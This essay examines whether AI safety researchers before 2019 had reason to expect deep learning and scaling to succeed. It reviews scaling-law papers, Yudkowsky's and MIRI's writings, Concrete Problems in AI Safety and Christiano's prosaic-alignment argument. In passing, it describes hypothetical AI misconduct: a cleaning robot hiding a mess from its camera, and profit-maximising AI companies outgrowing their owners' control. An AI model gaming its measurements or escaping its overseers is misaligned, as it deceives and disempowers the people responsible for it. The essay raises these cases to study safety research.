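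Amodei worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before he joined OpenAI. In 2017 he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he has since described it in interviews, he argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with the amount of computation, plenty of varied data, long training, a goal that a network can keep getting better at, and a few technical measures to keep training stable. This is almost exactly the scaling hypothesis defined in the opening section.

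But Amodei gave this account years later, when he was running Anthropic, a company that had bet on the idea. His public work from the period is at least consistent with it. The memo was the fullest statement of the scaling hypothesis by any of these six people before 2019, but no one outside OpenAI could read it in 2017, so it could not have influenced safety researchers elsewhere.

### The first broad measurements

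For most of this period, "more data helps" was a rule of thumb. In a December 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how much extra data helps in translation, speech recognition, image classification and language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text).

For each task they took a leading network design and split the training data into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. They trained networks of different sizes on each portion and looked for the size that made the fewest errors on a fixed set of unseen examples. The project used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

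Very small portions taught the networks almost nothing. Beyond some minimum, the error on every task followed a power law:

error = α · m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network, and β sets how fast the error falls. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. For speech β was 0.299, so ten times as much data roughly halved the error (10^(−0.299) ≈ 0.5). A hypothetical system that gets 20 per cent of letters wrong after training on 100 hours of speech would get 10 per cent wrong after 1,000 hours and 5 per cent after 10,000.

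The exponents in this table come from Hestness and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the formula.

| Task | β | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (first guess) | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% | 39,000 times |

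Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper, which was encouraging for believers in scaling. For example, two very different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same β, the measure of steepness, on next-word prediction. They wrote that new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas laboratories can buy data and computation.

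The same table could have discouraged anyone who hoped to reach general AI through language. The largest portion used for word prediction was 40 per cent of a billion-word collection. At the measured rate of improvement, halving the error would have taken more than ten trillion words. It might have been impossible with any amount of data, because nobody can predict text perfectly and every such curve must eventually flatten. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. Ten trillion words must have seemed an absurd amount in 2017, though today's leading models train on more.

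The result was not entirely new. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several earlier findings of power laws, mostly from 2015 to 2018, and Hestness and colleagues saw signs of one in a language experiment that Michele Banko and Eric Brill published in 2001. But these findings concerned single tasks, and a safety researcher in 2010 had no broad measurement to consult. Hestness and colleagues made no claim about general AI. They recommended using their curves to find faults in training and to plan how much data to buy.

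### Three hundred million photographs

Image networks had grown much larger since AlexNet, but the standard training set in 2017 was still about a million ImageNet photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) instead used a Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled them with 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network for two months on 50 graphics chips and stopped after four passes through the data, although a full run would have taken about ten passes.

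Sun and colleagues then trained the network further on standard tests. On ImageNet its first guess was right 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the same design trained only on ImageNet. On a test of finding objects in pictures, the average score rose from 76.3 to 81.4. When they used random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images, performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added a similar amount.

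A sceptic could point out that about 250 times as much data had raised accuracy on ImageNet by less than two percentage points. Sun and colleagues themselves wrote that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data". A believer could answer that the gains had not stopped, even though many of the labels were wrong. The team had also based its training settings on experience with a million images, and thought that its results understated what the data could do.

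Network size mattered too. On another object-finding test, the extra images added about 1.9 points for a network with 50 layers and 3 points for one with 152. An earlier group had trained on 100 million photographs and seen the gains level off, which Sun and colleagues blamed mainly on that group's smaller networks. So an experiment that enlarged only the data could make scaling look futile when the network was too small to benefit. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern with Instagram pictures in 2018, and network size seemed to limit those results too.

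Hestness and colleagues thought it curious that the Google team had found a logarithmic curve rather than a power law. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range, because m^(−β) is close to 1 − β · ln m when β · ln m is small. They differ greatly over a long range, where a score that rises with the logarithm of the data must eventually pass 100 per cent, which is impossible. The 2017 measurements covered increases in data of between 30 and about 1,000 times, and the scaling hypothesis required the trend to continue to many thousands of times more data.

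### Why the error does not reveal the abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of a larger network's error, nobody in 2018 could have worked out what the network would be able to do. The error is an average over many predictions, most of them easy. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a rough scale for models that predict text one character at a time, measured in bits per character, where lower is better. A model that guesses at random scores 8. Learning which letters are common lowers the score to about 5, and learning words lowers it to between 3 and 4. The model's sentences start to make sense at about 2, and people score about 0.7.

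Most of the improvement therefore comes from spelling and common phrases. Branwen gives the example of a model choosing between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream. Every reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but always getting it right would improve the average by less than 0.02 bits. Reasoning is probably rarer in ordinary text than pronouns, so a network could learn to reason without much visible change in its curve.

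Abilities can also appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a calculation right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes correctly in 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of cases. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Someone who checked only the final answers would see the model go from usually wrong to usually right, even though its average error per step had fallen gradually.

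Believers in scaling had to assume that once a network has learned everything easy, it can lower its error further only by learning causes, logic and people's intentions. They also had to assume that training would get that far in practice. No measurements yet supported this. Branwen writes that he could not refute the argument but never found it convincing. The network might need more text than exists, or its error might stop falling while it was still memorising facts. He knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

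### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

In *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, May 2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much computation had gone into training 15 well-known systems. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling about every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a 7-fold increase over the same period.

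OpenAI called growth in computation a key component of AI progress and advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018 if the trend continued. That comes close to a claim about timing, but the chart shows only how much computation the systems used, so it can't establish how much of their success came from computation. OpenAI acknowledged that massive computation sometimes only exposes the faults of current algorithms. Amodei and Hernandez had also chosen well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time, which favoured a steep line on the chart.

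Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. As a rough calculation, suppose the largest experiment costs $10 million and the price of computation halves every two years. Computation that doubles every 3.5 months grows almost elevenfold in a year, so the cost would grow about 7.6 times a year and pass $250 billion in the fifth year.

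He was right that the pace could not last. GPT-3, in May 2020, used only about twice as much computation as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. If growth had continued at the rate in OpenAI's chart, the largest system by then would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI also corrected its text. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier version, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for computation and 18 months for Moore's law, enough for a 12-fold increase. These changes were small, but more data brought a larger correction. In a sample of more than 100 systems, computation has doubled about every six months since 2010, which is much slower than OpenAI's figure but still means it quadruples every year. The critics were right about the cost of the 2018 trend, but anyone who concluded that scaling itself was about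 to end would have been badly wrong.

### How rare was the belief?

Branwen writes that in 2010 everyone who "genuinely believed in deep learning" would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and he counts three founders of DeepMind among them. Whether this is true depends on what they had to believe. If they only had to believe that deep learning would be useful, his estimate is too low, because Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all led research groups with students by then, and major conferences held workshops on the topic. Two or three years later, 67 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's small poll chose neural networks as a likely contributor to general AI.

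Perhaps almost no one believed the scaling hypothesis in 2010. Of the five believers Branwen names, Amodei was still a doctoral student in physics. Moravec's case did not depend on neural networks, and Legg and Schmidhuber both thought scale alone would not be enough. Sutskever was a student of Hinton's and had not yet made the argument he presented in his 2014 talk.

Branwen was also writing ten years after the event, and he had no way of counting. His account doesn't flatter him, which counts in its favour. He says he knew about the advocates of scaling between 2004 and 2010 and was highly sceptical, because their forecasts "smacked of numerology" and nobody then had a general algorithm that would improve with more computation.

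The reaction to GPT-3 is a better check, because there are records of what people did at the time. OpenAI's curves from January 2020 had indicated that larger language models would keep improving, and GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, continued the trend. If many researchers had already believed in scaling, they should have welcomed GPT-3 as confirmation and hurried to copy it.

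According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the consensus on GPT-3 was at first that OpenAI had spent absurd sums on modest gains. Branwen sums up this view with the title of a critical essay, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Opinion changed once people could try the model. Within about half a year the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and Branwen recalls researchers rushing to explain that they had expected the model's success.

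His account of the mood is one enthusiast's impression, but others can check what he recorded about rival models. In late October 2020, 152 days after the announcement, he knew of no comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3. Google and Facebook could easily have paid for a training run that cost a few million dollars. The delay suggests that few large organisations had been preparing to do the same thing, but it does not prove that they doubted scaling, because five months is a short time to build such a system and companies don't announce everything they start.

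Some researchers changed their minds even later. The essay quoted on New Savanna is by someone who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system that used far more computation beat his approach. He walked around a park in shock for an afternoon, then came to believe in scaling.

### Judging believers by hindsight

Branwen thinks that the success of deep learning was easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". In 2010 it was hard to know who they were, because other researchers were making equally bold bets. Douglas Lenat, who founded Cyc, had his own scaling hypothesis, that a program with enough hand-written facts could learn the rest by reading. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said his team could build a working model of the human brain within ten years, and he later led the Human Brain Project. Jeff Hawkins,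 whose 2004 book had popularized the ferret experiment, founded a company to copy the brain's general learning method. He started from much the same evidence as Cannell but chose a different technique.

None of these three bets has produced general AI, and few people now ask why safety researchers didn't follow Lenat. Suppose that in 2010 there were 20 such camps, all equally confident, and one turned out to be right. That camp would look prescient today, but an outsider who chose by confidence would have had a 1 in 20 chance of picking it.

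It is fairer to judge the believers by whether an outsider could have checked their reasons at the time. Moravec's could be checked, since anyone could follow the price of computation from year to year. Cannell's evidence about the brain was also public, and by 2015 he could point to deep learning's successes with images, speech and Atari games. But the most direct evidence for scaling, a curve that showed error falling predictably across several tasks, appeared only in the last 13 months of the period, and it covered none of the abilities that the critics thought were missing.

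## What did safety researchers themselves say about deep learning?

Safety researchers could read the same public evidence as everyone else. What they wrote about deep learning before 2019 falls roughly under four positions:

1. Deep learning will not lead to general AI.
2. It may lead there, but not soon.
3. It may lead there, but nobody could make the result safe.
4. The method matters little, because safety research should hold for any kind of AI.

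The shared-doubt explanation works only if some people thought deep learning would fail or take a very long time. A researcher who thinks nobody can make deep networks safe may still expect them to succeed, and may look for an alternative for that reason. A researcher who wants results that hold for any method doesn't need an opinion on deep learning. People can hold several of these views at once, and Yudkowsky came close to each at some point.

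Safety researchers never shared a single view of deep learning. Legg and Amodei, who both cared about safety, expected a great deal from growing computing power. Most of the statements expressing doubt come from Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered a correspondent who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from artificial neural networks, because very simple networks already worked well on some tasks. Yudkowsky defined classical AI as the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by high-level rules, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly. So he had known the case for neural networks for at least ten years when he published *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on 17 November 2008.

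In that post, he criticized a popular argument that the field needs neural networks because logical AI has failed for decades. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because the same reasoning would show that an AI with lemon glazing will work, since every AI so far has failed and none has had lemon glazing. The argument looks plausible only if logic and neural networks are the only two options, and Yudkowsky thought there were a great many. He described a robot that learned to run in about a minute, using a network of some twenty neurons. Its builders had studied biology closely and given each neuron its own equation. The network was not a logical system, and it hardly resembled the networks that engineers trained with backpropagation.

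He was firmer about classical symbolic AI, which he thought would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He had some admiration for backpropagation, writing that it worked well on many real problems and involved deeper mathematics than logical deduction did. He was astonished that researchers had needed 17 years, from 1957 to 1974, to get from the first simple networks to backpropagation, which in hindsight looked like a few hours' work. He took this as a reason to start early on the theory of safe AI. He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but he did not think this alone supported any conclusion.

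His readers still disagree about what he meant. Some take the post only as criticism of bad arguments, since a person can reject every popular argument for neural networks and still expect them to work. One piece of evidence for this reading predates the recent debate. In October 2012, within weeks of AlexNet's victory, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted a summary from the LessWrong wiki that described logical and connectionist systems as "just two different designs out of many possible ones". Whoever wrote the summary did not take the post as a forecast that neural networks would fail.

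Others think Yudkowsky expected little from the networks themselves, and his remarks in the comments support this view. One commenter argued that a network could not tell whether a large image showed one connected object or several unless it had about as many layers as the image had points. Yudkowsky replied that it would not be too surprising if nobody had trained a network to do this. Most networks detected local features, and connectedness is a property of the whole figure. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons", which was a judgement on the method, whatever he thought of the people promoting it.

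Two further posts have the same mixture. In *Failure By Analogy*, published the next day, he attacked the argument that neural networks should be intelligent because brains are. He wrote that standard networks resemble brains only superficially, and that earthworms have neurons too. His logic is right, because a design can share one feature with the brain without sharing its abilities. But the analogy was still useful, and Cannell later built a better argument on it by adding evidence about how brains learn.

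In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky recounted a conversation with a man who liked neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky had replied that not knowing how a system works is bad and cannot be what makes it work. He thought people who hoped to build an intelligence without understanding it had chosen a very hard route. Of his 2008 writing on the subject, this has aged worst, since companies now build their most capable systems this way. Although his defenders point out that the route is inefficient, because engineers leave the search to a training process that uses enormous amounts of data and computation, an inefficient method can still get results first.

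The posts don't argue that neural networks can't lead to general AI, but they would have given a young safety researcher in 2008 very little reason to study neural networks.

Another of his posts from 2008 suggests why he could accept that networks worked and still take little interest in them. With the right kind of neuron, he noted, a simple network is mathematically identical to naive Bayes, a standard way of combining evidence. Suppose half of all email is spam. The word "prize" is four times as common in spam as in other mail, and an unknown sender is three times as common. If the two clues are independent within each kind of mail, a message with both has odds of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1 of being spam. A neuron can get the same answer by adding the logarithms of the two ratios and passing the sum through an S-shaped function:

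P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ln 4 + ln 3)) = 12/13 ≈ 0.92

Yudkowsky guessed that this was one reason networks with S-shaped responses often did well, and he expected any method that worked to turn out to have Bayesian structure. Someone who thinks this way would be more interested in studying the ideal that the network approximates than the network itself.

He was also more careful about machine learning than about projects that advertised themselves as general AI. In a 2010 discussion he said that those projects failed immediately, but he attributed this to who used the label, reasoning that a sensible academic with part of a solution would call it ordinary AI to protect his reputation.

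### The objection that networks are opaque

Yudkowsky gave a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of slow improvement, but that users could not see how a network reached its decisions, and that this was hard to change.

This mattered because he expected "Friendly AI", his name for AI that reliably benefits people, to rewrite itself many times, and it would have to keep exactly the same goal throughout. Even a small risk of changing the goal in each rewrite would add up. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance of it surviving 100 rewrites would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Engineers who cannot read a system's goal from its weights have no direct way to check whether a rewrite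 has changed it.

Yudkowsky then described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field has mature, powerful techniques that combine to produce unfriendly AI, and nobody can build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work. Someone certain that neural networks led nowhere would have had little reason to fear this. The chapter is good evidence that in 2008 he thought they might contribute to general AI, and that he would have objected to them even if they worked.

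MIRI's researchers were still making a related objection eight years later. In a public Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2016 (MIRI 2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that MIRI was trying to push towards systems whose reasoning is "principled and understandable". He did not expect anyone to prove that a finished system was safe, though he hoped for some statistical guarantees. He was most worried that researchers would learn to build general AI well before they learned how to give it the right goals. He also mentioned an important disagreement with Christiano about how hard it would be to give a system the right goals without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

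In November 2018 MIRI went further and announced that it was looking for new foundations for building AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training deep networks. It did not claim these foundations would match existing methods for speed or convenience. Two years later MIRI said this research had largely failed.

By late 2018, MIRI was putting its effort into a safer substitute for deep learning, which meant it was treating deep learning as a serious contender for general AI. Its public case therefore did not depend on deep learning failing. Critics reply that a safer alternative is little use if nobody can get it to work, and that MIRI may have preferred one because it underestimated neural networks.

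### AlphaGo and the question of timing

Doubts about timing are easier to check than doubts about feasibility, because events can contradict them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and at this rate might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 20 months after the book came out. As he acknowledged, Bostrom had only extended a trend, but that trend came from programs without deep networks.

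Yudkowsky reacted before that match, in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion five games to none. He wrote on Facebook that this was a real warning sign, unlike the chess computer Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He was alarmed by the possibility that human intelligence is not very complicated and that current algorithms had hit on some of its foundations, but he did not conclude that deep learning in particular would produce general AI. He also mentioned, as an earlier sign, that one network design had learned many different computer games.

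That was a considerable change from 2008, when he had treated neural networks as an old idea that had been marketed well. In October 2017, after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, he wrote that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

The same month, he argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that experts' sense of their distance from general AI is unreliable. At a conference early that year, someone had asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that test common sense. The prediction held, but only just, since a network reached 90 per cent before the end of 2019.

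In March 2023, however, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not thought "just stacking more layers of transformers" would lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes.

The admission is valuable because he had something to lose by making it, but people often read too much into it. Transformers date from June 2017, so it can't be about what he thought in 2008 or 2012. It also concerns only the scaling of one design, and someone could have doubted that this would work while expecting deep learning to succeed with a few new ideas. In a TED talk weeks later, he guessed that an AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", so he allowed that scaling might be enough but didn't assume it.

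The closest thing to a number for MIRI's own view of timing in 2016 comes from Jessica Taylor, who led its new work on machine learning. A participant in MIRI's question session asked whether its staff agreed with the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, that "transformative AI" had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Taylor said that she did. Her answer suggests she did not think general AI was centuries away, but it covers AI of any kind, so her credence in deep learning could have been lower.

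### Research meant to hold for any method

MIRI's main research programme gave its staff little occasion to take a side. Soares and Benja Fallenstein set it out in December 2014 in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, usually called the agent foundations agenda. In the 2016 session Soares listed five of its large open problems:

- how to reason well about mathematical facts before proving them;
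- how to identify the best decision, given a model of the world and a utility function;
- how to learn about an environment from inside it;
- how to specify what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world;
- how to reason about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner.

Mathematical uncertainty is an example of a problem that depends little on the technique used to build an AI. Standard probability theory treats a reasoner as if it knew every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it must give each possible value of the trillionth digit of pi a probability of 0 or 1. A machine that has not calculated the digit should presumably give each of the ten values a probability of about 10 per cent. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published "logical induction", a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time. Roughly, one result is that if a reasoner using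 this method learns that its future self will be confident in a claim, it comes to think the claim is probably true.

Soares counted this as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems. He also said it was not a tool for aligning actual AI systems and was not very useful by itself. The same question could arise for a neural network, a logical program or some future invention, and the theorem does not concern how anyone trains a network.

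When someone asked how MIRI hoped to cover symbolic AI, deep learning and every other approach, Taylor answered that its researchers mostly asked how they would achieve a certain outcome if they already had a certain capability, such as unlimited computing power or an extremely powerful machine-learning system. Soares had defended this method in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that could in principle play it perfectly. The program was impractical because it needed far more computing power than anyone would ever have, but describing it showed what kind of problem chess was. Soares thought that nobody could yet write even an impractical program of this kind for safe general AI.

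Bostrom also kept an open mind on method, but he did so because he was surveying the possibilities. *Superintelligence* covers five routes to minds far beyond the human level: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better-organised groups of people. He thought AI was the most likely to get there first. He expected a general AI to have learning at its core, but did not commit to one method of learning. He described machine learning techniques as ways of approximating an ideal Bayesian reasoner. However, he worried that AI based on a partial understanding of the brain might be especially unsafe.

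This fits the poll he had run with Müller, in which experts had no clear favourite. A reader in 2014 would have finished the book worried about AI's goals, but without a particular reason to learn how neural networks worked or any reason to think they would fail.

Russell was more sceptical of deep learning than Bostrom, but he also warned that a field may be one idea away from a breakthrough without its experts knowing it. He often used the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

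He did not think that deep learning already was that idea. When Ford interviewed him in 2018, he stressed that AlphaGo combined a deep network with classical search. In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, he listed advances he thought general AI still required, including real understanding of language and the ability to build up concepts and theories over time. One of the field's most respected figures therefore doubted that deep learning was sufficient, and his doubts closely matched those of its critics.

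Russell's safety research, however, did not rely on deep learning. In 2016 he and his students described a machine designed to satisfy a person's preferences but uncertain what they are, so it must learn them by watching and asking. It would have a reason to let the person switch it off, because an attempt to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood something. Engineers could try to build such a machine with or without deep networks.

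### Two research plans for machine learning

In 2016 safety researchers published two plans that dealt directly with machine learning. One was MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues listed eight research problems. The paper does not state the assumption behind it, but Taylor explained it in the question session. She and her colleagues had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for general AI would arrive in about 20 years and be similar in kind to deep learning.

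For one of the eight problems, Taylor and her colleagues wanted systems that could detect when their training data fitted several different rules, and ask a person about the cases where those rules gave different answers. This problem closely resembles the flaw Marcus had found in his small networks, which learned the wrong rule from even numbers and gave no sign of uncertainty. Other problems were how to supervise a system that has more information than its supervisor, and how to build one that stops at a good enough result instead of pursuing its goal to extremes.

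Soares said MIRI was dividing its research time between this agenda and the one from 2014. He said the new work came from new researchers with their own perspectives, not from a change of strategy. Taylor said she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train learning systems with feedback. Two incoming researchers were going to work mainly on agent foundations, and MIRI hoped its next hires would work on the machine-learning agenda.

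These answers make it hard to say that MIRI as a body ruled out deep learning in 2016, because few people would devote a large share of a small institute's time to a scenario they considered absurd. MIRI could still have planned for the scenario without anyone there thinking it likely, and Taylor called hers a hypothetical.

The other plan, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Christiano and John Schulman, who were all working at OpenAI by that autumn, wrote it with Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects it. It may need to judge which objects are rubbish when its owner has little time to answer questions. It should not try out a wet mop on an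 electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper does not fit neatly under any of the four positions. It did not claim that deep learning would lead to general AI, and its argument did not depend on that claim. It deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, and every problem it listed would matter for an ordinary household robot, so the work would remain useful even if general AI never came. MIRI's agent foundations work was supposed to remain useful in a different case, where deep learning failed.

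It also reached people earlier arguments had not. Soares told the forum that several AI researchers, some quite prominent, had shared concerns about safety for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought *Concrete Problems* might mark the turning point. If he was right, the published record from before 2016 leaves out some researchers who knew deep learning well and were privately worried.

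### What people remember now

Recollections from the 2020s are weaker evidence than dated statements, and the source of one has since withdrawn it. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that Yudkowsky had said on Facebook in the mid-2010s that he expected symbolic AI, rather than deep learning, to lead to general AI. Versions of the story placed the exchange anywhere between 2014 and 2017. When the user repeated it in late 2025 in the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, another participant objected that it contradicted the line about a computer the size of the moon. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old comments, the user added a notice that the story had got important details wrong and that readers should treat it as unreliable memory.

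The same discussion includes a better-supported version of the criticism, from Clara Collier's Asterisk Magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She wrote that "like mainstream AI researchers at the time", Yudkowsky had not thought deep learning had much potential. She credited him with admitting the mistake, but complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same.

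Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was speaking for himself, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky. As Sabien understands it, Yudkowsky loosely held some guesses about which methods would work, some of them wrong, but his main concern was that any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be extremely hard to make safe. Sabien compared this to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, because people can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Sabien thinks deep learning makes the danger worse because engineers grow such systems instead of designing them.

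Other participants were not satisfied. One answered that a forecast about real machines has to be based on how those machines work, and that a poor record of predicting the technology should lower people's trust in the forecast. MIRI's present position is more specific than Sabien's summary. In its appeal, MIRI quotes the book's warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

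Sabien's account is second-hand, and he gave it in a discussion where people were deciding whether to donate. But it agrees with the 2008 chapter and the 2014 agenda, neither of which depended on deep learning failing. It fits less well with the tone of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, where he wrote a good deal about neural networks, little of it encouraging. If Sabien is right, Yudkowsky shared the common doubt about deep learning, but it had little effect on what he chose to work on.

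## Did doubt about deep learning justify not working on it?

A researcher with good reasons to doubt that deep learning would lead to general AI still had to decide how much work it deserved. That decision depended on how likely this outcome seemed, how bad it would be to be unprepared, how much early work would help, and whether anyone else was already doing it. Working on it could therefore make sense even if the outcome seemed very unlikely, just as it can make sense to buy a smoke alarm without expecting a fire.

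### How much work does a 20 per cent chance deserve?

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten safety researchers divide themselves between two kinds of work. Some number n of them study how to make deep learning systems safe, and the others work on mathematical theory in case general AI comes from a different method. They give deep learning a probability p of leading to general AI. Returns are logarithmic, which means that going from one researcher to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. The expected value of their work is then:

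V = p · ln n + (1 − p) · ln(10 − n)

The best split is n = 10p, so a credence of 20 per cent gives deep learning two of the ten people.

Theory might also help if deep learning succeeds. If theory supplies a fraction s of the value in that case, the best number of people to assign to deep learning becomes n = 10 · p · (1 − s). When s is one half, that number falls from two to one.

| Credence in deep learning | People, if theory helps only with other methods | People, if theory supplies half the value anyway |
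|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 |

In this model, the best number of people is zero only if the credence is zero or theory supplies everything. This result depends on the formula, in which complete neglect counts as infinitely bad because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Replacing ln n with ln(n + 1), and changing the other term in the same way, removes this feature. In the first case, where theory helps only with other methods, the best whole number is then one person at a credence of 20 per cent and nobody at 10 per cent.

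Under the same milder formula, about nine of a hundred researchers would work on deep learning if it had a 10 per cent chance of success. A handful of doubters in 2008 could therefore defend ignoring deep learning more easily than a larger field could in 2016.

The calculation also applies to the whole field rather than to each institute. If two of the ten researchers already work on deep learning at one company, the other eight can reasonably all do theory. MIRI could make that argument in 2017, when DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, but not in 2008, when hardly anyone was working on the safety of neural networks.

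### Christiano's argument

In November 2016 Paul Christiano published an essay called "Prosaic AI alignment", which argued that even people who doubted deep learning should work on making it safe. His argument has five premises:

1. Engineers might build general AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence.
2. If they did so now, nobody would know how to make it act on human wishes.
3. Building it would teach them little that they need to solve this problem, so the work can start now.
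4. Much of the work would still be useful if general AI did require new ideas.
5. Nobody has shown that the problem is impossible to solve.

Christiano put the chance of such "prosaic" general AI above 10 per cent and knew of no convincing argument against it. He also thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require people to understand how to think. He guessed that somebody who had to write down a concrete design for general AI in 1990 could easily have given the same group of methods a 10 to 20 per cent chance. If he is right, researchers in 2000 already had some reason to work on neural networks, but he made this guess with hindsight.

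To show the danger, he imagined using reinforcement learning to train an automated company that maximises its profit. The company might benefit everyone as long as its shareholders control its hardware and the law can restrain it. But reinforcement learning optimises something easy to measure, and nobody knew how to use it to train a system to pursue what its owners really want. Such companies could eventually become more powerful than their owners and the police. Society could agree to restrict them, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

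The premise about starting now is most relevant to people who thought deep learning was at an early stage. In 2016 researchers could already write a program that might reach superhuman performance with enough computing power and adjustment, but they didn't know how to write one that would make the result safe. Christiano thought that having the finished AI might make researchers several times more efficient, but that they would still lack the idea needed to make it safe.

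Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting for technical details. If the right safety method depends entirely on a network's design, and there is a 50 per cent chance that engineers will use the most likely design, a researcher who prepares for that design now gets half the expected value. Knowing the design would therefore at most double the value of the effort. When a reader questioned this, he explained that he meant the first unit of effort, and that someone who prepared for the wrong design might achieve far less.

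By the first formula above, a 10 per cent credence would justify one researcher in ten. Christiano went much further, concluding that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Much of the difference was due to timing. He guessed that an hour of safety work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. He also thought AI that arrived early was much more likely to be prosaic, since there would be less time for new ideas.

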